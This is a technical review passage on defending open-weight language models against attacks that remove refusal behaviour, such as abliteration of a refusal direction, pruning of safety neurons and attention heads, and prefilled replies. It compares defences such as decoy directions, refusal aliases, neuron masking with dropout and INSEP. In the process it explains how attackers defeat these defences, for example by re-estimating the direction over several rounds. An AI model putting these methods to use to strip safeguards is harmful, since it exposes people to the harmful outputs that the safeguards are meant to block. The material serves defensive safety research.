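Coalson and Hong tested five models on 200 harmful requests, using six attacks that change only the prompt, including optimised suffixes, rewrites by another language model, persuasive arguments and reversed word order. The next table gives percentages before and after the training. Attack success is the average over the six attacks, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

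| Model | Attack success | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts answered | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 | 99.3 → 97.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 | 98.9 → 98.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 | 97.5 → 97.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 | 97.4 → 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 | 98.7 → 98.4 |

Across the five models, attack success averaged 1.6%, down from about 28%. The most successful attack, reversed word order on Gemma 2 9B, still worked 21.5% of the time. An older method, which trains models to withstand harmful disturbances to their activations, averaged 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. DeepRefusal averaged 3.3%.

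Coalson and Hong report that the trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts overall. They answered 97.5% of ordinary prompts, almost as many as before training. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the rate fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, mostly because of Llama 2 and the larger Gemma. There were only 50 of these dangerous-looking prompts, so each one counts for two percentage points. The other defences did worse, averaging 70.5–77.8% across both kinds of prompt.

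An attacker can also try many random variations of each request, for example by shuffling letters and changing capitals. With up to 7,200 variations per request, the attack success rate after the training was 14% on Llama 2 and 12% on the smaller Gemma, down from 98% and 82% before it.

### Removing one, several or all of the directions

Coalson and Hong removed the first of the ten directions learned by Llama 3 8B, then the first two, and so on until all ten were gone. Attack success rose from 0% to only 1%. They compared this with a model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, which left it free to reuse the earlier ones. For that model, attack success climbed steadily to 97% as they removed more directions. It had learned several refusal directions, but the remaining ones did not compensate for those removed.

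The 1% result is impressive, but the test was favourable because the model had been trained to refuse under almost exactly these conditions. The model must be refusing through something other than the ten directions, and an attacker would search for it. Coalson and Hong searched the finished models again and removed one new direction at a time. Removing averaged directions succeeded at most 1.5% of the time in four models. Removing directions found with gradients succeeded 17.0% of the time in Llama 3 8B and at most 1.5% in the other three. Removing several new directions together would be a stronger attack.

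The ten directions also differ in how much they affect refusal and how active they are. Five of them each reduced compliance to below 80% when added to harmless requests, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. In normal use, the first five were clearly active on harmful requests, while the last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

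The prompt attacks also weakened the five active directions together. Optimised suffixes reduced the activity of all five by 10–15%. Two other attacks reduced the activity of the first two by 53–58% and of the next three by 25–45%. No attack eliminated all five, and the remaining signal was usually enough for a refusal. But because the failures are correlated, five directions give less protection than the example with independent failures would suggest.

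All these models answer without a separate reasoning stage. Coalson and Hong warn that models trained to reason first may refuse through different mechanisms, so the method might not work on them directly.

### More than a few tokens deep

Refusal can also be concentrated in one part of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes safety training as shallow if it mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a refusal phrase was enough to bring its safety close to that of a model with safety training. A model with shallow safety training looks safe in ordinary tests, but its safety quickly breaks down if something makes the reply begin another way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense.

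An attacker who controls the model can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. The model may still detect the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply into the middle of harmful replies. The activations at those tokens clearly showed that the content was harmful, and this signal was stronger later in the reply. It was much weaker at the reply's own tokens.

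Protecting the refusal direction does not necessarily protect against prefilling, and the reverse is also true. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of DeepRefusal separately on Llama 3 8B, with these attack success rates in per cent:

| Training | Direction removed | Reply prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| With harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| With the direction removed | 0.0 | 83.7 |
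| With both | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each part protected only against the attack it imitated. Coalson and Hong found the separation less clear. In their tests of Llama 3 8B, training with harmful openings also reduced the success rate of removing the averaged direction to 2.0%, though removing a direction found with gradients still worked 16.0% of the time. After training with their own method, which does not use harmful openings, prefilling worked on the same model 83.5–87.5% of the time. In both Gemma models and in Qwen, it worked at most 5.5% of the time after the same training.

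### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Chat models usually refuse briefly and in similar words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniform wording concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained three models on longer refusals, without removing any direction during training. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request, and then gave an ethical reason. GPT-4o wrote 4,289 of these refusals, and the researchers added 5,711 harmless examples.

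They then recalculated the directions on each trained model and abliterated the model with the direction that reduced refusal the most while keeping at least 70% of the replies coherent. The table gives refusal rates in per cent on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
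| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The original models lost 78 to 80 percentage points, while the models with longer refusals lost at most 9. The edit also damaged these models more. Afterwards, only 89.1% of Llama 2's replies were coherent, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. The smallest model lost about 5 points on MMLU.

The refusal rate may be too high because the judge model only classified replies as safe or unsafe. Nonsense, or a neutral overview with no refusal after it, could count as a refusal. A second judge gave similar rates of 89–95%, but it also judged safety rather than refusal.

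The experiment also lacked a version trained on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from the extra safety training. In the ReFAT and DeepRefusal studies, ordinary refusal training usually gave little protection against removing the direction, though it halved the attack's success in one test on Gemma 7B. Such training probably would not explain a difference of about 70 points or more.

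### Does the wording change the representation?

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. Their main evidence is how much abliteration reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The distance fell by 26–38% in the original models, but by only 10–18% in the models with longer refusals.

The distances themselves fit the explanation less well. After abliteration, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts was 83.3 in the original Llama 2 and 61.0 in the version with longer refusals, yet the original refused only 20.7% of the harmful prompts. As earlier evidence suggested, a model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and still comply with them.

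Timing could also explain the result. A longer refusal starts like a helpful answer and declines only later, so the activations just before the reply may contain little of the signal that causes the refusal. An attack based on those activations would then remove the wrong direction, even if the refusal depends on a single direction that could be found mid-reply. Brugere and colleagues also say that longer refusals spread refusal over token positions, and that they were tested only against the usual difference-in-means method.

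*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides better evidence that wording can change the representation. Labunets varied the openings of short refusals. When training makes a particular first word more likely, it pushes the activations towards the direction that produces that word. Refusals that all start with "I'm sorry" therefore push in much the same direction, while refusals with different openings push in different directions.

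Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank. For a matrix whose rows are the changes for individual examples, it is

stable rank = (sum of all squared entries) / (largest squared singular value)

The denominator measures how much of the total lies along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if every row lies along one direction, and it rises as the rows spread out. For a table that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25. If refusals are split evenly among four first tokens, it is 4.

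To test the effect on refusal, Labunets trained versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the version. Labunets compared the versions once each refused about 60% of the questions. In versions trained with more first tokens, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reduced refusal less.

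Varied openings may therefore explain part of the benefit of longer refusals too. An overview of email fraud and one of shoplifting start with different words, so the longer refusals changed both the length and the opening. No experiment has separated the two effects. Labunets used one small model, removed only one direction, and does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence by themselves.

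## Can refusal be spread over many neurons and heads?

During training, a defender can switch off the neurons or attention heads that normally produce refusals, instead of removing a direction, so that other parts of the model learn to refuse as well. The defender switches them back on afterwards.

Four methods use some version of this idea. Huang and colleagues introduced attention-head dropout in 2025. The other three work on neurons in the feed-forward blocks. SafeNeuron came out in February 2026, and two more followed in August. Xie and colleagues (not the group behind DeepRefusal) described Distributed Safety Alignment in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, and Gao, Quan and colleagues described their method in *NeuronGuard*.

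| Method | Parts it chooses | Updates the choice? | What happens to them in training | Weights it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-head dropout | Random heads in every layer | Yes, by a new random draw each time | Off for harmful requests | Whole model |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts | No | Frozen but still active | All except the frozen ones |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | Neurons that contribute most to refusals, plus random others | Only the random part | Off | Feed-forward blocks |
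| NeuronGuard | Neurons that best predict harmful prompts | Yes, every 200 steps | Off in one of two passes | Small added matrices (LoRA) |

### Dropping attention heads at random

Attention-head dropout turns off heads at random, without first identifying the important ones, while the model trains on harmful requests. Each head has a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to keep the average total the same. All heads stay on for harmless requests. Huang and colleagues had found the most important heads in the middle and later layers, but they applied dropout to every layer so that the method would not depend on the details of one model.

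Four models were trained on their own replies to 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, then tested with an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts. Before this training, the attack produced harmful answers 100% of the time in both Llama-3 and Qwen-2. Training cut this to 1.3% in Llama-3 but only to 21% in Qwen-2. Three other prompt attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on any of the trained models.

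Switching off heads also became less effective. Huang and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction for each trained model and ranked its heads again. As they switched off the highest-ranked heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly. No score on seven ability tests fell by more than 2.5 percentage points, and over-refusal hardly changed.

The experiment did not include a model trained on the same data with all heads on, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training rather than from the dropout.

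### Freezing neurons without switching them off

SafeNeuron selects neurons using two scores, whose formulas appear in a later paper by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving the Safety Barrier*. Let d be a neuron's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The scores are

effect size = d / (standard deviation of the neuron's activation)

activation shift = (d − average d in the layer) / (standard deviation of d in the layer)

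The first score is high if the neuron clearly separates the two kinds of prompt, and the second is high if the neuron responds to harmful prompts unusually strongly for its layer. SafeNeuron selects every neuron that passes a threshold on either score. Like the activation scores described earlier, both measure only correlation.

SafeNeuron then freezes the chosen neurons and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that freezing a neuron fixes its weights but doesn't switch it off, so the model can still use it to refuse. If the frozen neurons already produce a good refusal, the other neurons may have little left to learn.

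The standard test for these methods repeats the selection on the trained model, sets all the chosen neurons to zero, and uses Llama Guard 3 to count harmful answers to 313 requests. The table shows the counts after this pruning. "Preference training" is similar safety training without freezing.

| Model | Original | Preference training | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
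| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

Freezing made a large difference in Qwen2.5-14B but almost none in Llama-3.2-3B, where preference training alone had nearly the same effect. Even with SafeNeuron, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

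Li and colleagues kept the freezing but changed the training examples. They switched off the chosen neurons and collected harmful requests that the model then answered. With the neurons back on but frozen, they trained the model to prefer its original refusals to those answers. After pruning, Qwen2.5-7B gave 26 harmful answers and Qwen2.5-14B gave 5. Training can evidently make refusal much harder to remove by pruning even when all neurons stay on, if the training examples include answers the model gave with the chosen neurons off.

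### Choosing neurons by their effect on refusal

Distributed Safety Alignment chooses neurons by estimating how much the model's refusals depend on them. It applies the gradient estimate that Wei and colleagues used for weights to a neuron's activation a. If L is the loss on a set of refusals, switching the neuron off changes L by about −a × ∂L/∂a. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, so Xie and colleagues call the result a Taylor score:

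S = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

The average is taken over the tokens in each example, then over the examples. The score estimates how much switching the neuron off would weaken refusal, counting any case where this would strengthen refusal as zero. For a token where the neuron's activation is 2, a gradient of −0.3 contributes a value of 0.6 to the average, while a gradient of +0.3 contributes zero.

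Xie and colleagues ranked all the feed-forward neurons together and switched off the top 8,000, about 1.5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, throughout training. They trained only the feed-forward blocks, using both refusals and helpful answers, and kept the same neurons off for both. Choosing neurons at random, or by activation or gradient alone, gave less protection.

### Why the remaining neurons need dropout

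If the same 8,000 neurons were off throughout training and all the others stayed on, refusal could move to a new small set of neurons, and an attacker who repeated the search would find it. Xie and colleagues therefore also apply dropout to the remaining neurons. Each of these neurons has a 15% chance of being off at each token, and the method scales up the ones that stay on to compensate.

To see why this spreads refusal out, suppose each remaining neuron j contributes cⱼ to a refusal score, and the contributions simply add up. Dropout with probability p leaves the average score unchanged but makes it vary:

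variance = p / (1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²

If one neuron contributes 10 to the score, the sum of squares is 100 and the variance is about 17.6. Splitting that contribution equally over 100 neurons reduces the sum of squares to 1 and the variance to about 0.18. The training loss rises more when the score drops than it falls when the score increases by the same amount, so a variable score has a higher average loss than a steady one with the same mean. Training therefore favours many small contributions over a few large ones.

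The same sum limits the damage from pruning. Removing any K neurons lowers the score by at most

√(K × Σ cⱼ²)

With 100 equal neurons, a total score of 10 and K = 10, the actual loss is 1 and the limit is about 3.2. Most of the score would remain even at that limit.

This simplified argument assumes that a neuron's contribution stays the same when others fail. It covers only removal, not overriding, and Xie and colleagues do not present it as a guarantee for a whole model.

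### How much of the protection comes from masking and dropout?

Distributed Safety Alignment cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from 279 to 9 under the strongest version of the standard pruning test. The pruned model still worked normally. It scored 61.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 62.6% before pruning, and it answered all the harmless test prompts.

But most of this improvement did not require the full method. Xie and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, masking without dropout, and dropout without masking, and each left between 21 and 38 harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounted for at least 241 of the 270 harmful answers that the full method eliminated, and the combination of masking and dropout accounted for the rest. The type of training evidently matters too, since preference training on the same model left 245 harmful answers.

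The test result also depends on how the attacker chooses neurons. With SafeNeuron, Llama-3.2-3B gave only 20 harmful answers under the standard test, but 304 when the attacker used gradients to choose the same number of neurons to remove. Distributed Safety Alignment's protection carried over to the gradient-based attack, under which the model gave 15 harmful answers.

Xie and colleagues then pruned the trained Qwen2.5-7B in rounds, searching for new refusal neurons each time. Harmful answers rose to 38 after they removed 7,401 neurons and to 39 after 10,191. In another test, they repeatedly removed the most important neurons until refusal weakened by a set amount. They had to remove 183 neurons from the original model and 8,004 from the trained one.

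The second figure is close to the 8,000 neurons that were turned off during training. This may be because training protects the model only against about as much damage as it simulated. Testing this would require repeating the measurement on models trained with different numbers of neurons turned off.

The number of neurons switched off in training also affects how helpful the model is. With 1,000 off, the trained model gave no harmful answers under the standard pruning test but answered only 32.5% of harmless prompts. With 3,000 off, it again gave no harmful answers under that test and answered 92.5% of harmless prompts, so the pruning test does not measure helpfulness. With 8,000 off, it answered every harmless prompt but gave nine harmful answers after pruning. On a separate test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the final model refused 4.8%, compared with 4.0% for the original.

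The method can fail when the original model has little refusal to spread. LLaVA-1.5, which takes images as well as text, gave harmful answers to 283 of 313 requests involving explicit images before any pruning. After training, it still gave 182 harmful answers, and pruning raised this to 231, close to the 243 that the original model gave after pruning.

### Updating the choice during training

As training changes the model's weights, the neurons that matter most for refusal may change too, so NeuronGuard searches for them again every 200 steps. In each layer, it trains a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then chooses the 5% of neurons with the largest classifier weights towards "harmful".

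The method runs each harmful request through the model twice, once normally and once with the chosen neurons off. Its safety loss is

L_safe = L_normal + L_off + KL(P_off ‖ P_normal)

The first two terms train the model to refuse in both cases. The third is low when both versions give similar probabilities to every possible next token, not just to those in the refusal.

NeuronGuard is meant for developers who are fine-tuning a model for another purpose, such as classifying film reviews. The safety training and the main task can pull the weights in opposite directions. When their gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, the method removes the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random:

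g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂) g₂ / (g₂ · g₂)

Gao and colleagues tested the models with the pruning attack from *NeuroStrike*. After a Llama model was fine-tuned on film reviews, the attack succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 22% with SafeNeuron and 4% with NeuronGuard. Accuracy on the reviews was 92%, compared with 93% without a defence.

Updating the selection of neurons seems to have mattered in this experiment. When Gao and colleagues used SafeNeuron's one-off selection and left the rest of NeuronGuard unchanged, the attack succeeded 29% of the time. With a new search every 800 steps, it succeeded about as often, at 26%. Searching every 50 steps reduced attack success to 1%, but took about three times as long as searching every 200 steps and lowered accuracy on the reviews to 88%.

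*Mask2Shield* shows that a fixed choice of neurons can also work. Ying and colleagues chose neurons once, switched them off while the model learned to refuse, and let all the weights change. After this training, ten models each gave between 1 and 44 harmful answers out of 313 under the standard pruning test, compared with 80 to 279 before. The test's selection method differed from the one used in training. NeuronGuard's models were also learning another task, which may have made the original choice go out of date faster.

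It is less clear why NeuronGuard needs the third term in its loss. Without that term, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, even though the model was still trained to refuse with the chosen neurons turned off. After refusal training with no neurons turned off, the attack succeeded slightly less often, 71% of the time. Gao and colleagues say the term prevents unstable training, but neither *Mask2Shield* nor Distributed Safety Alignment uses it on harmful requests.

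Gao and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to defeat NeuronGuard. One repeated the search and removal for five rounds and succeeded 9% of the time. The other used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier to find neurons and succeeded 5% of the time.

### What NeuronGuard's guarantee covers

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that NeuronGuard lowers an upper limit on the attack success rate. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, and the attacker can exploit each one with probability α. If these chances are independent, the probability of exploiting at least one is

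P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If NeuronGuard switches off a share ρ of those neurons, only (1 − ρ)s remain, so the probability becomes

P′ = 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s)

With ten neurons, α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the probability falls from 0.89 to 0.36. The guarantee also requires the model to behave similarly with the chosen neurons on and off. If η is a limit on the average KL divergence between the two cases, the condition is

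η ≤ (P − P′)² / 2

which in this example means that η can be at most about 0.14.

The main problem is that the proof assumes the chosen neurons are still off during the attack. NeuronGuard turns them off only during training. They are on again in the released model, so the attacker can exploit all ten neurons rather than only two.

The formula does not describe redundancy either, because it assumes that exploiting any one neuron may be enough for the attack to succeed. Under that assumption, spreading refusal over 20 neurons instead of ten makes the limit worse, raising P from 0.89 to 0.99. In a model with real redundancy, the attacker would have to disable many neurons, so adding more would make the attack harder.

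The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only the safety neurons, and only by a limited amount. It therefore does not cover several attacks described earlier, including setting a neuron to an extreme value, removing the refusal direction, changing attention heads and fine-tuning the model. Even under these assumptions, it compares only upper bounds on the attacker's success rate, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual rate is lower.

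### Many neurons can write to one direction

The most informative test of Distributed Safety Alignment removed the refusal direction instead of neurons. The table shows how many of the 313 requests received harmful answers.

| Model | Original | Preference training | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 | 295 | 295 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 133 | 55 | 113 | 17 |

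In Qwen2.5-7B, the training that made removing neurons much less effective gave almost no protection against removing the refusal direction. Xie and colleagues say the method's redundancy also protects against this attack, but only the Llama result supports that.

The Qwen result makes sense because many neurons can write to the same direction. A neuron with activation aᵢ and output weights wᵢ adds aᵢwᵢ to the residual stream. If u is the refusal direction, with length 1, the neurons' combined contribution along it is

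Σ aᵢ (wᵢ · u)

Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 along the refusal direction u, for a total of 10. Removing ten of these neurons leaves 9, so the model still refuses. Projecting out u leaves zero, however many neurons contributed.

Switching off neurons in training does nothing to discourage this arrangement. Later layers already turn a signal along u into a refusal, so the easiest way for other neurons to restore refusal is probably to write to u as well. NeuronGuard may encourage this arrangement by training every refusal towards one fixed sentence, since Labunets found that refusals with the same opening concentrate the signal. Gao and colleagues did not test removing the direction, nor did Huang and colleagues for models trained with head dropout. Ying and colleagues say that their tests do not cover such attacks.

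The Llama model was different before any extra training. With its refusal direction removed, it gave harmful answers to only 133 of the 313 requests, so it may already have had other ways to refuse. Preference training alone reduced that number to 55, which suggests that practice at refusing also contributed to the further drop to 17. Xie and colleagues did not measure how many directions either model used, so it is uncertain why the models differed.

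A single neuron can also contribute to several refusal directions. For example, one neuron might add 5 along each of two perpendicular directions, where 5 along either is enough to make the model refuse. The model can still refuse if one direction is removed, but removing the neuron eliminates both contributions. Training a model to refuse without its usual directions therefore doesn't necessarily protect it against pruning.

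Coalson and Hong tested this on models trained with their method of removing one refusal direction after another. They used the procedure of Wei and colleagues to find and remove parts that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. This reduced accuracy on harmless prompts much more in the trained models than in the originals. Coalson and Hong interpret this as a sign that the neurons have become more redundant. It could also mean that refusal now shares more neurons with the model's other abilities, so that an attacker who prunes refusal would damage more of those abilities too.

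## Can a defender hide the refusal direction instead?

In abliteration, the attacker estimates the refusal direction and then removes it. The training methods described so far try to preserve refusal after the removal. Other defences interfere with the estimate, so that the attacker removes a direction that matters less for refusal. The defender changes the weights before releasing the model, and the protection works only if attackers can't get the original weights.

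### Moving refusal to random directions

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the refusal signal to random vectors, called aliases. Let u be a refusal direction of length 1, a an alias, and W a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a single direction, the edit is

W′ = W + (a − u)uᵀW

If W would add y to the stream, W′ adds y − (u · y)u + (u · y)a. Like abliteration, the edit removes the part of y along u, but it then adds a scaled by u · y. With u = (1, 0, 0), a = (0, 0.2, 0.1) and y = (5, 2, 1), the new output is (0, 3, 1.5).

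Later layers are still set up to read the refusal signal along u, so Truong also edits each matrix W that takes its input from the stream. The method calculates a correction M that makes W(x′ + Mx′) as close as possible to Wx, where x is the original stream and x′ is the stream after the first edit. The correction covers only the main patterns in x′, which leaves some noise in the model. Neither edit requires training.

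Truong recalculated the refusal direction on two models protected with aliases, abliterated them, and scored how much refusal remained, with higher scores meaning more refusal. In Llama 3 8B, abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without aliases and from 10.2 to 7.8 with them. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without aliases and from 7.2 to −1.3 with them, so the attack still partly succeeded. We can't tell how often the abliterated models would answer harmful requests. Truong gives rates of 1–2% for the protected models, but the unprotected ones have similar rates, so the figures seem to come from tests before abliteration.

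The aliases hardly affected Llama's other abilities, but Gemma's score on GSM8K fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes this to the larger edit used on Gemma, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. The study tested only one kind of attack, and Truong acknowledges that aliases make refusal harder to locate but no stronger.

### Adding a false signal

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction in place and add a stronger signal, the decoy, at right angles to it. They rewrite a few neurons that normally have little effect. Each rewritten neuron responds to the refusal signal by adding this to the residual stream:

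s × βa² × σ(βa) × d

Here a is the component of the neuron's input along the refusal direction, d is the decoy direction, and s and β set the strength. The function σ is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. When s and β are both 1, a = 4 adds 15.7 along d, while a = −4 adds only 0.3. The decoy is therefore much stronger on harmful prompts and dominates the difference in means.

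A decoy can protect refusal in the following way. Each pair of numbers here gives the component along the refusal direction, then the component along the decoy. Suppose that, on harmful prompts, an early layer adds a decoy of (0, 12) and a later layer adds a refusal signal of (3, 0). After both layers, the attacker measures a difference of (3, 12) and estimates the refusal direction as (0.24, 0.97).

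If the attacker removes a separate direction at each layer, the decoy disappears at the early layer, and the stream is (3, 0) after the later layer. Removing (0.24, 0.97) then leaves about (2.82, −0.71), so almost all of the refusal signal survives. However, removing the later estimate at both layers would eliminate both signals in this example, so the protection depends on how the attacker uses the estimates.

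The decoy's position in the network also matters. In a Qwen3 model, one attack succeeded 80% of the time when Muhamed and colleagues put decoys in the layers that produce refusal, and 35% of the time when they put them in earlier layers.

To find good decoy directions, they combine four losses:

- A refusal loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- A retention loss keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.
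- A confusion loss simulates the attack, by estimating a direction and removing it, and penalises any change in the model's predictions.
- A first-token loss makes a refusal more likely than an agreement at the start of the reply. Without it, the model can learn to agree first and refuse halfway through the sentence.

Random decoys gave little protection in Llama 3 8B. Removing the estimated directions still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% with no decoys and 1.8% with optimised ones. The rate was 43.2% without the confusion loss and 41.8% without the first-token loss.

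The table shows the results for six models. Attack success is the average over four versions of the attack and three judges. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the models answered fully when not under attack.

| Model | Attack success, % | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 → 1.8 | 94.8 → 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9 → 5.0 | 98.0 → 93.6 |
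| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 → 8.0 | 94.8 → 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 → 0.0 | 80.4 → 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 92.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 → 2.0 | 96.8 → 90.8 |

One run takes about two minutes on a data-centre GPU and uses 256 prompts, while the trained defences in the comparison took 1 to 15 hours per run. The best settings differ between models, and Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 combinations for each model. At two minutes per run, that would take about an hour.

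They acknowledge that decoys can increase over-refusal, which happened in four of the six models. To repair this, they calculate a direction from harmless prompts that the protected model refuses and remove it from some of the weights. This raised Llama 3's answer rate on dangerous-looking but harmless prompts to 99.2%. It also raised the success rate of the automated tool Heretic against the decoys from 18.0% to 22.3%, compared with 88.7% on the unprotected model.

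### Estimating the direction again

After removing the decoy, the attacker can find the refusal direction with a second estimate. In the example, the difference left after the first attack is (2.82, −0.71), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the refusal direction. Removing the direction of this difference as well would eliminate most of the signal.

Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with up to eight rounds of estimation, removing all the earlier directions before each new round. The attack succeeded up to 65% of the time, even against a version with several decoys. The researchers say that repeated estimation remains a problem for every defence they tested. They also prove that a strong enough decoy limits how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal, but the proof covers only a fixed set of measurements, not new ones taken after each removal.

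Adding decoys helps against an attacker who removes several directions at once, but makes each decoy weaker if their total strength is fixed. If that total is B, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, each of k equal decoys has strength B/√k. For example, a total of 12 allows one decoy of strength 12 or four of strength 6. In Llama 3, going from one decoy to four raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 27% when it removed a single direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when it removed 16.

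Simpler ways of disguising the refusal direction failed once the attacker recalculated it. Rotating the direction still let 68% of attacks succeed, because the rotated signal still lay along one direction. Another edit made each matrix add a decoy in fixed proportion to its refusal signal, but 92% of attacks succeeded because removing the combined direction of the two signals removes both.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) corrupts the refusal signal at one layer and trains the next layer to restore it. The attacker measures the corrupted signal, while the rest of the model uses one close to the original. The study ran Heretic on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and kept only edits that barely changed replies to harmless prompts. With the defence, the most damaging of these edits left an average refusal rate of 71.75%, compared with 16.25% without it. When the study allowed much larger changes to harmless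 replies, the rate with the defence fell to 54%. The study did not test other ways of estimating the refusal direction, and does not claim that the defence protects against fine-tuning.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP, the training method developed by Brugere and colleagues, reduces the difference that the attacker measures instead of adding a false one. Let r be the difference in means for a batch of prompts, scaled to length 1. The method calculates each activation's component along r, then measures how well this separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones:

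separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose the harmful prompts have a mean of 6, the harmless ones a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The separability is (6 − 2)² / (1 + 1) = 8. If training moves the means to 4.1 and 3.9 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The two groups then overlap almost completely, and the difference in means reveals little about refusal.

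Training cannot lower this measure just by making all the activations smaller. Halving them would reduce the squared difference from 16 to 4 and the total variance from 2 to 0.5, so the separability would still be 8. At each step, the method picks the prompts that are currently easiest to separate and recalculates r, because the direction changes as the model learns.

Training only to reduce separability could destroy refusal along with the signal, so INSEP adds three losses. A refusal loss trains the model to reproduce its original refusals of harmful requests, and a compliance loss trains it to reproduce its original answers to harmless ones. A prefill loss trains it to refuse even when the reply already starts by agreeing.

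Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B with one loss left out at a time. A classifier scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.801 after directional ablation and 0.101 with prefilled replies.

| Training | Harm after directional ablation | Harm with prefilled replies | Coherent replies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.052 | 0.022 | 100.0 |
| No separability loss | 0.381 | 0.010 | 99.6 |
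| No refusal loss | 0.263 | 0.008 | 99.1 |
| No prefill loss | 0.270 | 0.062 | 99.6 |
| No compliance loss | 0.030 | 0.010 | 58.7 |

Reducing separability provides much of the protection against ablation, since training with only the other three losses left much more harm. The version trained without the compliance loss had the lowest harm after ablation, but only because it often failed to give a usable reply.

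Brugere and colleagues checked whether the two groups really overlapped in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, the component along the estimated direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.997. After training, the AUROC was 0.488, about chance. But a linear classifier that also took into account how the activations vary in each direction still scored 0.999, so INSEP had hidden the difference from the standard estimate without removing it from the model.

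An attacker could instead remove the classifier's direction, but this produced a harm score of only 0.036 in the protected model, about the same as removing the difference in means (0.032). The classifier's direction separated the prompts even in the first layer of the original model, so it probably reflects their content more than the decision to refuse. The protected model must be refusing through something else, which Brugere and colleagues did not identify. They also did not test whether an attacker could use optimisation to find a new refusal direction in the protected model.

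### Hiding compared with redundancy

If refusal still depends on one hidden direction, an attacker who finds that direction can disable refusal by removing it. Redundancy is meant to let other parts of the model still produce a refusal after such an attack. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because one successful attacker can share the edited copy with everybody.

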